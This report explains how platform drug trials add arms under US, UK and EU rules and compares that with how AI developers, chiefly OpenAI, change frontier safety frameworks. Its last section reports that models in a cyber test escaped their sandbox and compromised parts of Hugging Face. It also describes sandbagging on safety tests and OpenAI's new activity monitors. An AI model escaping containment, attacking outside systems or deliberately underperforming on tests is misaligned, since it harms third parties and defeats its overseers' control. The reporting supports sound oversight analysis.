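The probability that the drug was better than control was above 99.9% for tocilizumab and 99.5% for sarilumab, so both passed the 99% threshold. The sarilumab group had only 48 patients, so the size of the drug's benefit was still very uncertain. The domain kept recruiting until April 2021. REMAP-CAP's *Results and Publications* reports later medians of seven days free of organ support among 972 patients on tocilizumab and nine among 485 on sarilumab. The median was zero for the 378 patients on anakinra, which blocks a different immune signal, and for the 418 controls.

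### Antivirals and other results

The antiviral domain tested lopinavir–ritonavir and hydroxychloroquine, alone and together. Among critically ill patients, 106 of 353 controls died (30%), compared with 88 of 249 on lopinavir–ritonavir (35%), 17 of 49 on hydroxychloroquine (35%) and 13 of 26 on both (50%). The last two groups were very small. The statistical model, which also counted days of organ support, estimated at least a 98% probability that each of the three treatments was harmful.

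GloPID-R's *European Commission* reports that full doses of anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, helped hospital patients who were not critically ill but did not improve outcomes in intensive care. If the organisers had kept the trial's original entry rules, they would have found only the lack of improvement in intensive care.

The trial also continued to test hydrocortisone in severe pneumonia without COVID-19. *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* compares 536 patients on the seven-day course with 122 who received no hydrocortisone. The probability that hydrocortisone was better was 9% to 16%, depending on which patients the analysis included. The evidence is weak, since the 95% interval for the relative risk of death runs from 0.81 to 2.80, but it points in the opposite direction from the COVID-19 result. This supports the decision to model the two kinds of patient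 separately. The choice mattered less in early 2020 because the trial had few earlier patients whose data it could borrow.

### How far the plan had foreseen the event

The pandemic appendix could not specify which organism would cause the next pandemic, but it assumed that the organism would cause severe pneumonia and send people to intensive care. COVID-19 did both. The patients were similar to those the trial already enrolled and were in the same hospital units, and the outcomes that mattered were still death and organ failure. Doctors could recognise an eligible patient before anyone understood the virus.

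The appendix also allowed any part of a hospital that could provide organ support to count as intensive care, in case the usual intensive care beds ran out. It included a way to handle patients whose test results were late or unreliable, and it let the data monitoring committee discuss important results with public health authorities before publication.

The same plan would have helped little in some other emergencies. The plan cites Zika and Ebola among the outbreaks that had shown the need for preparation, but neither typically causes severe pneumonia. A trial of treatments for Zika would have needed different patients, hospitals and outcomes, and almost nothing in the appendix would have applied. REMAP-CAP shows that researchers can prepare for an unknown disease of a familiar kind, but it is much weaker evidence that they can prepare for an unfamiliar kind.

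Even within that class, the organisers had to go beyond the plan. Angus and colleagues report writing a separate core protocol, REMAP-COVID, so that hospitals wanting to enrol only COVID-19 patients could join more easily.

### What the modules cost

The amount of paperwork helps explain why. The 2017 core protocol has 83 pages, the pandemic appendix 29 and the antiviral appendix 30. The *European Region-Specific Appendix* (2019) adds 22 and the *Statistical Analysis Appendix* (2019) another 23. That makes 187 pages for a European hospital offering a single domain, compared with 22 for RECOVERY, although the REMAP-CAP versions date from different years.

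Modules limit the disruption from each change, but changes still require local work. By January 2020 the trial had approval in 13 countries, and every new domain needed ethics approval wherever hospitals wanted to offer it. Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Canada each had their own sponsor and public funding. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) describes starting the trial at its first American site, a health system in Pittsburgh. The work there included winning over the health system's leaders, setting up remote consent and coordinating with other COVID-19 studies.

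The statistical model is another drawback. It estimates the effects of all the treatments together, adjusts for age, hospital, severity of illness and 13-week periods, and updates patients' odds of being assigned to each treatment as results arrive. No simple formula gives its false-positive rate, so the statisticians have to simulate the trial and repeat the simulations when they add treatments. Angus and colleagues concede that the expertise is scarce and concentrated in a few companies. One of them, Berry Consultants, helped to design REMAP-CAP. The trial's statisticians offer their design software free to academic groups, which should help, but a hospital or ethics committee still has to trust much of the model without checking it.

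Separate models for pandemic and other patients also have a drawback, because the statisticians can study how two treatments interact only if the treatments' domains are in the same model.

Giving hospitals flexibility also makes some comparisons less reliable. In the steroid domain, each hospital could choose which two or three options to offer. Of the 536 patients who took hydrocortisone for pneumonia without COVID-19, 197 were at hospitals that did not offer both the seven-day course and no hydrocortisone. Those patients had no randomised controls at their own hospital, so the statisticians had to run a second analysis without them, which left 339 patients on hydrocortisone and 116 controls.

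### A template for other trials

EU-PEARL, a European partnership of 36 companies, universities, patient groups and other organisations, turned the core-and-appendix structure into templates. It worked from the standard protocol of TransCelerate BioPharma, a drug-industry initiative, and finished in 2023. *Developing generic templates to shape the future for conducting integrated research platform* (Gidh-Jain, Parke and colleagues, 2024) describes templates for a master protocol, a treatment appendix, a statistical plan and a monitoring committee's charter, along with guidance for the cover letter to regulators.

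The treatment appendix has been described as a simplification of REMAP-CAP's domain appendix. It covers one treatment and its control group, whereas a domain appendix covers several competing treatments. This suits a trial in which different companies own the drugs, since each company can concentrate on its own appendix. It is less suited to finding the best combination of treatments, which was one of REMAP-CAP's main aims.

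Gidh-Jain and Mercado's *Enabling Platform Trials with Master Protocols* leaves treatments out of the master protocol because adding details for every new drug would make it unreadable. In the template, protocol writers instead explain how they will choose drugs, calculate the sample size for each comparison and control false positives. They also address whether adding an arm should change the statistical tests. The team used feedback from REMAP-CAP and HEALEY ALS, and other groups in EU-PEARL used the templates to design trials in tuberculosis, depression, liver disease and neurofibromatosis.

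None of the templates is for a pandemic appendix. They help researchers add a new drug for a disease they already study, which is the easier part of what REMAP-CAP attempted. There is also little evidence yet that the templates save time. Gidh-Jain and colleagues can count downloads but acknowledge that tracking how people use the documents is harder. In the European Union, a sponsor adding a treatment must still resubmit the master protocol with the new appendix.

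European regulators told the team that a single document could also work instead of separate appendices. STAMPEDE and RECOVERY both added many treatments in a single document. Modules are most useful when a trial expects many additions. With only a few, keeping track of separate versions may be more work than revising one protocol.

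## What approval a new arm still needs in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, approval of a master protocol does not authorise arms that join later, although people sometimes claim it does. A sponsor that adds a drug has to submit it for review, and the reviewers can refuse it. REMAP-CAP's organisers had a narrower aim, which was to have research approved by regulators and ethics committees before a pandemic began.

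The first approval settles the shared procedures, the oversight committees and the rules for analysing each comparison. But the reviewers have not yet seen evidence about the next drug, so they still have to judge its dose, its risks and what the consent form says about it.

A sponsor can get a change approved in advance if it can describe the change completely. STAMPEDE's regulator confirmed that stopping an arm for lack of benefit was already part of the approved design. An approved protocol can also include an arm that isn't open. RECOVERY's organisers put infliximab in their protocol but never recruited anyone for it. In both cases the reviewers knew which drug was involved.

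### A new drug under the FDA's draft

The FDA's June 2026 draft on master protocols gives the most detailed procedure. The agency marks the draft "Not for Implementation" and uses "should" in it for recommendations, not requirements, but the investigational drug regulations it cites are binding.

Suppose a platform trial is testing drugs A, B and C, and its sponsor wants to add drug D, which belongs to another company. Under the draft, the process would go roughly like this:

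1. D's owner tests it in people under D's own Investigational New Drug application (IND). If D has no such file, perhaps because its owner developed it entirely abroad, the trial's sponsor consults the FDA.
2. The owner signs a statement that lets the sponsor refer to D's file. The sponsor also provides an investigator's brochure for D, which summarises what is known about the drug for the doctors in the trial. The FDA wants a separate brochure for each drug.
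3. At least 48 hours before submitting the new substudy, the sponsor notifies the FDA's project manager.
4. The sponsor submits the substudy as a protocol amendment, with a clean copy, a copy showing the changes and a list of them. The cover letter reports the status of every substudy, including which are open or complete and how enrolment stands.
5. The sponsor waits at least 30 days after submitting before it starts the substudy, so that the FDA can review the risks to participants.
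6. An ethics board reviews the amended protocol and the new consent form.

The 48-hour notice does not give anyone the power to refuse the change. The 30-day period matters more because the FDA can use it to impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a study. If the FDA does not impose a hold and the ethics board has approved the change, the sponsor can begin without the FDA issuing an approval.

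The 30-day wait is longer than the binding rules require for an amendment. Under the FDA's regulations, a sponsor can start using a changed protocol once it has sent the change to the agency and an ethics board has approved it. The same applies if D's owner adds a separate trial to D's existing IND. Under these rules, D could start sooner in its own trial than in the platform, although a cautious company might wait for the FDA's comments in either case. The FDA says it has these procedures for updates because platform trials can change rapidly.

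When a basket trial covers diseases that different FDA divisions review, the sponsor may file a separate IND for each substudy. Adding a sixth substudy would then take seven submissions: the new IND, a notice to the master protocol's IND and a notice to each of the five existing substudy INDs.

### Consent and ethics review

The consent form has to cover every arm a participant could be assigned to, so the sponsor revises it when a drug joins or leaves. Some trials let people consent to only some of the drugs. The FDA says the randomisation system in those trials must not be able to assign them to the others.

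The FDA recommends one central ethics board for the whole trial. This avoids repeating the review at every hospital, but new arms may still be slow to open. NCI-MATCH had a central board and sometimes needed nearly a year to open one.

If participants in a US trial are in immediate danger, the sponsor can change the protocol to remove the hazard before the FDA and the ethics board review the change, then notify both. British rules have a similar exception for urgent safety measures. A sponsor can therefore close an arm in an emergency much faster than it can open one.

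### Why one substudy can stop while the others continue

The FDA may impose a full hold on the trial if a problem affects the overall protocol, and therefore every substudy. If the problem affects only certain substudies, the agency may impose a partial hold, which stops those and lets the rest continue.

Suppose inspectors find a contaminated batch of drug B. The contamination doesn't make A or C more dangerous, so the FDA can stop B alone. No new participants would receive B, and under the regulations people already taking it should normally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. If the problem were a risky biopsy that every participant undergoes, stopping B would not help, and the FDA could halt the whole trial. A single mistake in a shared procedure can therefore stop every comparison at once, a risk that separate trials don't have.

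People who join the control arm during a partial hold on B could not have been assigned to B, so they are not concurrent controls for it. If 30 people join the control arm each month for a year and B is on hold for three of those months, A and C each have 360 concurrent controls while B has 270. The hold may also change the odds of assignment, and statisticians then have to account for the separate periods when they analyse A and C.

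The draft is less clear about how partial holds work when each substudy has its own IND. The FDA could put one of those INDs on hold or put a partial hold on the master protocol's IND, but the draft describes only the second option. Al-Faruque reported on 31 August 2026 that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization had asked the agency to clarify this.

### What else industry asked the FDA to change

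The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, welcomed the draft's fuller treatment of holds and amendments. It warned that the FDA's review divisions might apply the advice inconsistently, and asked for more guidance on how companies in the same trial should coordinate their safety work.

The FDA wants a master protocol's trial to be the only one under its IND. PhRMA's main procedural objection was to filing a new IND for every master protocol. It wants companies to be allowed to use an existing IND when the same sponsor and FDA division already oversee the drug's development. This seems reasonable for a basket trial of one company's drug, but less so for a platform trial involving several companies, because a separate IND keeps the shared trial apart from each company's other studies.

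The group also defended asking people for consent to a drug's substudy after assigning them to it. It argued that the FDA's worry about mismatched groups doesn't apply when a trial tests one drug in several diseases, or when drugs are given by different routes. The first point is correct but has little bearing on the FDA's advice, which concerns trials in which several drugs share a control arm. The second is weaker because, between its two randomisations, HEALEY ALS lost slightly more people from an injected drug's regimen than from an oral drug's, which is the kind of difference that worries the FDA.

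The Biotechnology Innovation Organization raised the problem that, under the FDA's preferred approach, a single consent form gets longer as arms join. It asked the agency to extend its existing advice on simpler consent forms to platform trials.

### Britain: a decision within 35 days

New UK clinical trial regulations came into force on 28 April 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026). The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics review, worked on the reforms with the drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Changes to an approved trial are now called modifications. The HRA applies the new timetable to any substantial modification submitted since 28 April, including new arms in older trials such as RECOVERY.

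The MHRA's guidance for sponsors, *Clinical trials for medicines*, lists adding an arm as a "Route A" substantial modification, meaning one likely to substantially affect participants' safety or rights or the reliability of the data. Using a different drug is on the same list, and the MHRA says this applies to platform, basket and umbrella trials too.

The authorities have seven days to check that the application is complete, then 35 days to issue a joint decision. If they don't approve the change, the sponsor has one chance to respond, within 60 days, and the authorities then have ten days to decide. The process can take up to 42 days, or up to 112 if the sponsor has to respond, and longer if the sponsor gets an extension. The MHRA expects almost all decisions to come sooner, and the HRA says only a minority of applications lead to a request for more information.

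A British sponsor needs a favourable decision before it can add an arm, whereas an American sponsor can go ahead if the regulator does not respond. The decision may come with conditions, which the sponsor usually has to meet before adding the arm. If the final decision is unfavourable, the sponsor can appeal within 28 days or submit a new application and pay the full fee again.

Under a faster path, Route B, the MHRA automatically approves a change within 14 days if regulators in the EU, the wider European Economic Area or the United States have already accepted it. The trial must not be the drug's first in humans, and the documents must be the same and contain nothing specific to Britain. A sponsor can demonstrate US acceptance by showing that 30 days passed without a clinical hold. These conditions seem broad enough to include a new arm, but the MHRA doesn't say so, and its own examples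 put new arms in Route A. The route may make little difference in practice, because if the change also needs ethics review, as a new drug's consent form would, the sponsor still has to wait for the joint decision, which can take 35 days.

The MHRA's *Tab1. Route B substantial modifications in Modifying a Clinical Trial Approval* also includes changes to the trial's primary objective and design changes that significantly affect the statistics. The MHRA can therefore automatically approve quite large changes to a trial's plan under Route B, as long as the sponsor knows of no significant new safety concern about the drugs.

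A sponsor also has to consider whether a modification changes the trial so much that it becomes a new trial, which needs a new application. Adding a second drug for the same disease is unlikely to raise that question, but the case is harder when the sponsor adds a new disease, as RECOVERY did with influenza.

Even complete pre-authorisation would save little time. A British review can now take 42 days if the reviewers have no questions, which is less than 5% of the median 30 months it took to open a new arm in STAMPEDE and two other British platform trials.

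### The European Union: one assessment and many decisions

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) also requires approval before a sponsor makes a substantial modification, which it defines much as the UK does. The regulation has no separate procedure for platform trials, and the sponsor resubmits the master protocol with each new appendix.

When a trial runs in several EU countries, one of them leads a joint assessment of the drug, its risks and the protocol. Each country separately assesses matters such as the consent form and the suitability of its hospitals. For a new arm in an existing trial, the authorities have six days to check the application, 38 to assess it and five to issue their decisions, or 49 days in all. Requests for more information can extend this by up to 31 days. For a new trial, the limits for the same steps are ten, 45 and five days, or 60 in all, so adding an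 arm saves only 11 days of formal review.

Each country makes its own decision, but it can reject the joint conclusion only on limited grounds, for example if participants would receive worse treatment than they normally would there, or if it has concerns about safety or the reliability of the data. It must also refuse if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country. A new arm might therefore open in nine countries but not in a tenth, and the statisticians would then leave the tenth country's control patients out of the new drug's main comparison.

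### What ICH E20 adds

International guidance on adaptive designs does not fill the gap. The FDA's E20 draft does not mention platform trials by name, and it excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. It does cover dropping arms, in a section on treatment selection that describes a trial starting with several drugs or doses and continuing with the better ones after an interim analysis. The sponsor has to name all the candidates beforehand, give the expected rule for choosing among them and plan for participants whose treatment stops. This description fits STAMPEDE's decision to drop celecoxib but not its later addition of abiraterone.

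The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, whose members run trials for drug companies, asked for explicit recognition of platform and basket trials. Its request appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026). Recognition would help sponsors explain their designs but would not authorise a new drug, because that power comes from national and EU law.

Most of the debate has been about other aspects of adaptive designs. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that the agency received 22 comments and that industry groups objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than fixed ones. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations pointed out that a trial without interim analyses may continue long after it should have stopped for futility. That is a good argument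 for planned stopping rules, but it doesn't address adding a drug that nobody had named when the trial began.

The draft E20 guideline has been out for consultation since June 2025. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, a report by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic on the council's June 2026 assembly, lists an annex on good clinical practice as a final guideline, but not E20. There seems to be no public report that the council has adopted E20 since that assembly. The council scheduled its next assembly for 17 and 18 November 2026.

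### The three systems compared

The review times below assume a complete application and no questions from the reviewers.

| System | Agreed beforehand | Reviewed for each new arm | Time for review | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FDA draft) | Shared procedures, committees, analysis rules and planned adaptations | The drug's data, dose and risks, the substudy's design and the consent form | At least 30 days between submission and start | The FDA, by imposing a hold; the ethics board, by withholding approval |
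| United Kingdom | The approved protocol, including its rules for dropping arms | The new drug or arm, its effect on safety and data, and the consent form | Up to 42 days | The MHRA or the ethics committee, through their joint decision |
| European Union | The approved protocol, though the sponsor resubmits it with the new appendix | The drug, its risks and the changed protocol jointly; the consent form and hospitals in each country | Up to 49 days | Each country for its own hospitals, including on the basis of a negative ethics opinion |

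## How AI developers add a hazard category, and what happened at OpenAI in August 2026

The sponsor of a drug trial needs outside reviewers' approval to add an arm, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves which hazard categories to test for and when to add or remove one. OpenAI has changed its categories repeatedly since 2023. In the summer of 2026, it also had to decide how to keep training models that were more dangerous than it had expected, and its framework covered only part of that problem.

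### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, these frameworks include tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities. They also include conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards are too weak.

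The developer chooses the hazard categories and sets one or more capability thresholds in each, which are levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Each category has its own tests, but all the categories share the same committees and reporting procedures, much as substudies share a master protocol.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has two thresholds in each main category, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

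### How OpenAI's list changed

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". A new category would have gone through these steps:

1. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, watched for new kinds of catastrophic risk by following research and the misuse of existing models.
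2. It wrote a case for the change, with the proposed text and the evidence for and against, and put it in its monthly report.
3. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the case, and its chair sent it to the company's leadership with suggested next steps.
4. The leadership decided, and could do so without waiting for the group.
5. The board could reverse the decision.

The framework also had a fast track for severe risks that developed quickly. Its procedure for adding a category was fairly complete, but it gave little detail on how to find one. Its sample scorecard rated "unknown unknowns" as a low risk both before and after safeguards, although nobody can rate a risk they haven't identified. The ratings were only illustrations.

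In April 2025 OpenAI divided the list in two. It tests for tracked categories and prepares safeguards for them. Research categories are hazards that it is still learning to measure, or abilities that could undermine its safeguards. To become a tracked category, a hazard has to meet five criteria:

- plausible: someone can describe how the AI would lead to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can follow the relevant ability closely;
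- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: people could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Measurability is the hardest criterion for a newly discovered hazard to meet, because nobody has yet built a test for the hazard. It would probably start as a research category, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests and, where feasible, to share summaries of its findings. That is sensible for a slow-moving risk, but if the hazard appears in a model already in training, the developer may need safeguards before it has a good test.

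The 2025 version lists a planned response for each research category. For example, if a model seems to be sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a safety test than it could), OpenAI would either find a way to prevent or correct for the sandbagging, or use a high estimate of the model's true ability. These plans are useful because OpenAI can follow them without first moving the hazard to the tracked list.

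Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its attention to emerging threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others were concerned about the changes.

### Persuasion leaves and manipulation arrives

OpenAI removed persuasion altogether as a hazard category in 2025. It said that persuasion did not meet its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

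This argument is reasonable for ordinary political propaganda, but less convincing for the highest level in the 2023 framework, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests and called it a powerful weapon for controlling nation states. Harm from such a model would surely be severe. If the problem was that nobody could measure the danger well, OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category.

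Manipulation returned 13 months later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework counts a risk as severe if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

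| Hazard | December 2023 | April 2025 | Governance framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Named, but the tiers concern mainly biological and chemical threats |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Named, without defined tiers |
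| AI improving itself | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked | Three tiers, as part of loss of control |
| Models acting or copying themselves without human direction | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Research | Three exploratory tiers, as part of loss of control |

OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and says monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before it. This may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model. But without tiers, no level of manipulative ability would oblige the company to act before release.

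OpenAI had removed manipulation from one of its hazard lists under its own criteria, and the EU Code is the most likely reason that manipulation later appeared on another. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's governance framework lists the same four.

The Code also requires each signatory to list risks beyond those four that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The signatory must then decide which of them are systemic, using what it knows about the model and similar ones. OpenAI says it identifies risks from its own research and from outside experts and governments, but the categories it currently addresses are the four named in the Code.

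Other developers have treated manipulation differently. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model would reach the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would likely result. In April 2026 the company added tracked levels to the framework.

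Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recognised the risk from highly persuasive models in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but left it out of its commitments because it did not think the risk was well enough understood. The February 2026 version puts more weight on regular public risk reports, which could discuss a hazard before the company has set a threshold for it.

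So in 2025 one developer removed this hazard, another added it and a third was waiting for better evidence, although all three were looking at much the same technology. They probably reached different decisions because they define severe harm differently and disagree about how well a company must be able to measure a hazard before making commitments about it.

### Who can change the list

| Document | Who can propose a change | Who approves it | When others see it | Can an outsider refuse it? |
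|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | The Preparedness team or any other team | Company leadership, though the board could reverse it | No deadline | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 governance framework | The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership or any of five senior officers | No approver named; two board bodies receive material changes "for oversight" | Published within 30 days afterwards | No |
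| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 version | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Published before the change takes effect | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | The EU's AI Office receives the new framework within five business days | Not in advance |

Google DeepMind also relies on internal bodies. Its framework names several Google councils that may approve the response when a model nears a threshold.

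The EU comes closest to having an outside reviewer. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand changes to a model that poses a systemic risk, restrict the model, or take it off the market. But a company doesn't need the Commission's agreement before it edits its list of hazards.

OpenAI can publish a material change to its governance framework up to 30 days after making it, the same deadline California's law sets. The FDA, by contrast, wants a new substudy submitted at least 30 days before it starts. OpenAI must include a justification, so outsiders can criticise the decision, but only after it takes effect.

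The lack of prior approval matters less for adding a hazard category than for removing one. A new drug exposes people to a new risk, but a new hazard category usually makes the developer more careful, so developers shouldn't have to wait a month for approval to add one. Removing a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion, or raising a threshold usually makes the developer less careful. None of the procedures in the table makes it harder to loosen the rules than to tighten them.

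### How well developers look for unknown risks

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

Looking for unknown risks was one of the weakest areas, and the researchers found that nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to do it. Companies also rarely gave numbers for the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

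These scores measure what companies have written down. A developer might search hard for new hazards without describing the search in its framework, or describe a good procedure and not follow it. There was a dispute about whether the second happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. The 2023 framework had made that team responsible for searching for unknown risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

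The 2025 framework also has a looser testing schedule. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. The 2025 version applies mainly to models that OpenAI is about to deploy, internally or externally. OpenAI will also choose a point during development to test a model if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. That works only if the forecasts are good, and they won't include a hazard that nobody expects.

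### From the Hugging Face incident to the restart

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not among the models that escaped.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face incident; OpenAI halts some training |
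| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has Critical cyber capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses further incidents, then pauses training again |
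| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in training |

OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

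It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards whatever scores well. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research systems, attack them in tests and extend the monitoring.

OpenAI described this pause in August, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. The Astra finding therefore did not cause it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and OpenAI then spent more time on safety.

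Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on 6 August, based on expert opinion and a few days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

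OpenAI then paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and began to monitor all of Astra's use as an agent, including in training. Later tests supported the concern. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of that material in training and built another test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and operating system.

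OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for more than two weeks. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

### What the framework had foreseen

In its August statement, OpenAI said it needed "a broader approach" that extended beyond the existing framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." However, the company had already described much of what happened.

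| Part of the response | What OpenAI had written beforehand | What it did in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the cyber hazard | A tracked category since 2023, with a Critical threshold | Applied the threshold to Astra |
| Slowing a Critical model | Halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new controls |
| Safeguards for a Critical model | No finished standard; OpenAI expected to update the framework first | Wrote and introduced controls during the summer |
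| A model escaping its sandbox | Named as a danger in 2025 | Strengthened isolation and monitoring after it had happened |
| Pausing several models after an incident | A general incident plan, with no published trigger for a training pause | Paused for two weeks |
| Restarting a run | No published test for ending such a pause | Set new requirements while the run was on hold |

The 2023 framework included a similar scenario, in which the Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting a model and forecasts that the next model will reach Critical cyber capability within six months. The company uses its fast track and stops training the next model until it has sufficient safeguards. The scenario was right about the hazard and roughly right about the response, but it gave the company months of warning. In 2026, OpenAI was still working out what safeguards it needed for a model that might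 already be Critical.

OpenAI addressed this gap in one sentence of the 2025 version, saying it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. At the time of the Astra announcement, almost 16 months later, the company was still applying the 2025 threshold. The threshold worked well. Under the 2023 wording, a model had to either find and exploit flaws "across all software projects" or plan and carry out novel attacks. In 2025 OpenAI narrowed the first test to many hardened and important systems, a standard that a model can reach sooner and testers can more realistically check.

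OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports the slowdown as something the framework required, but the company halted only some of the work. This may have been consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and the rule requires it to specify the controls, not to finish installing them. But OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the July incident, and it did not say that they were complete by 7 August. Because OpenAI writes the standard and also decides when it has specified enough, outsiders can't tell from the published documents whether it followed its own rule.

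The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain as an unknown risk. The 2025 framework warned that a model with High cyber capability and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The framework also listed undermining safeguards as a research category, and the May 2026 document included evading a developer's controls under loss of control. OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol at the High cyber threshold.

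OpenAI had already named the danger, and its failure was mostly in applying safeguards to it. According to Constantin, Pachocki said that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI says it had concentrated monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run that used tools. It also says that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which suggests that it protected its products better than its research, a gap that a longer list of hazards would not have fixed.

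OpenAI improvised the pause. Its May 2026 document describes a plan for investigating and containing incidents, and a training pause could count as containment, but the document gives no trigger for pausing several models and no condition for ending a pause. If OpenAI found evidence that a safeguard was failing, the 2025 framework required it to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. To its credit, the company did considerably more, but outsiders had no rule for judging whether a two-week pause was long enough.

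OpenAI also created much of the new monitoring system after the incident. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI requires this process for all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol.

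The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A group of models that needs 1,000 chips would therefore need about 200 more. The figure covers only the monitored work, so Constantin overstates it by calling it a fifth of the machine. A developer under commercial pressure will notice that much extra computing, which is a reason to set the requirement before the next incident.

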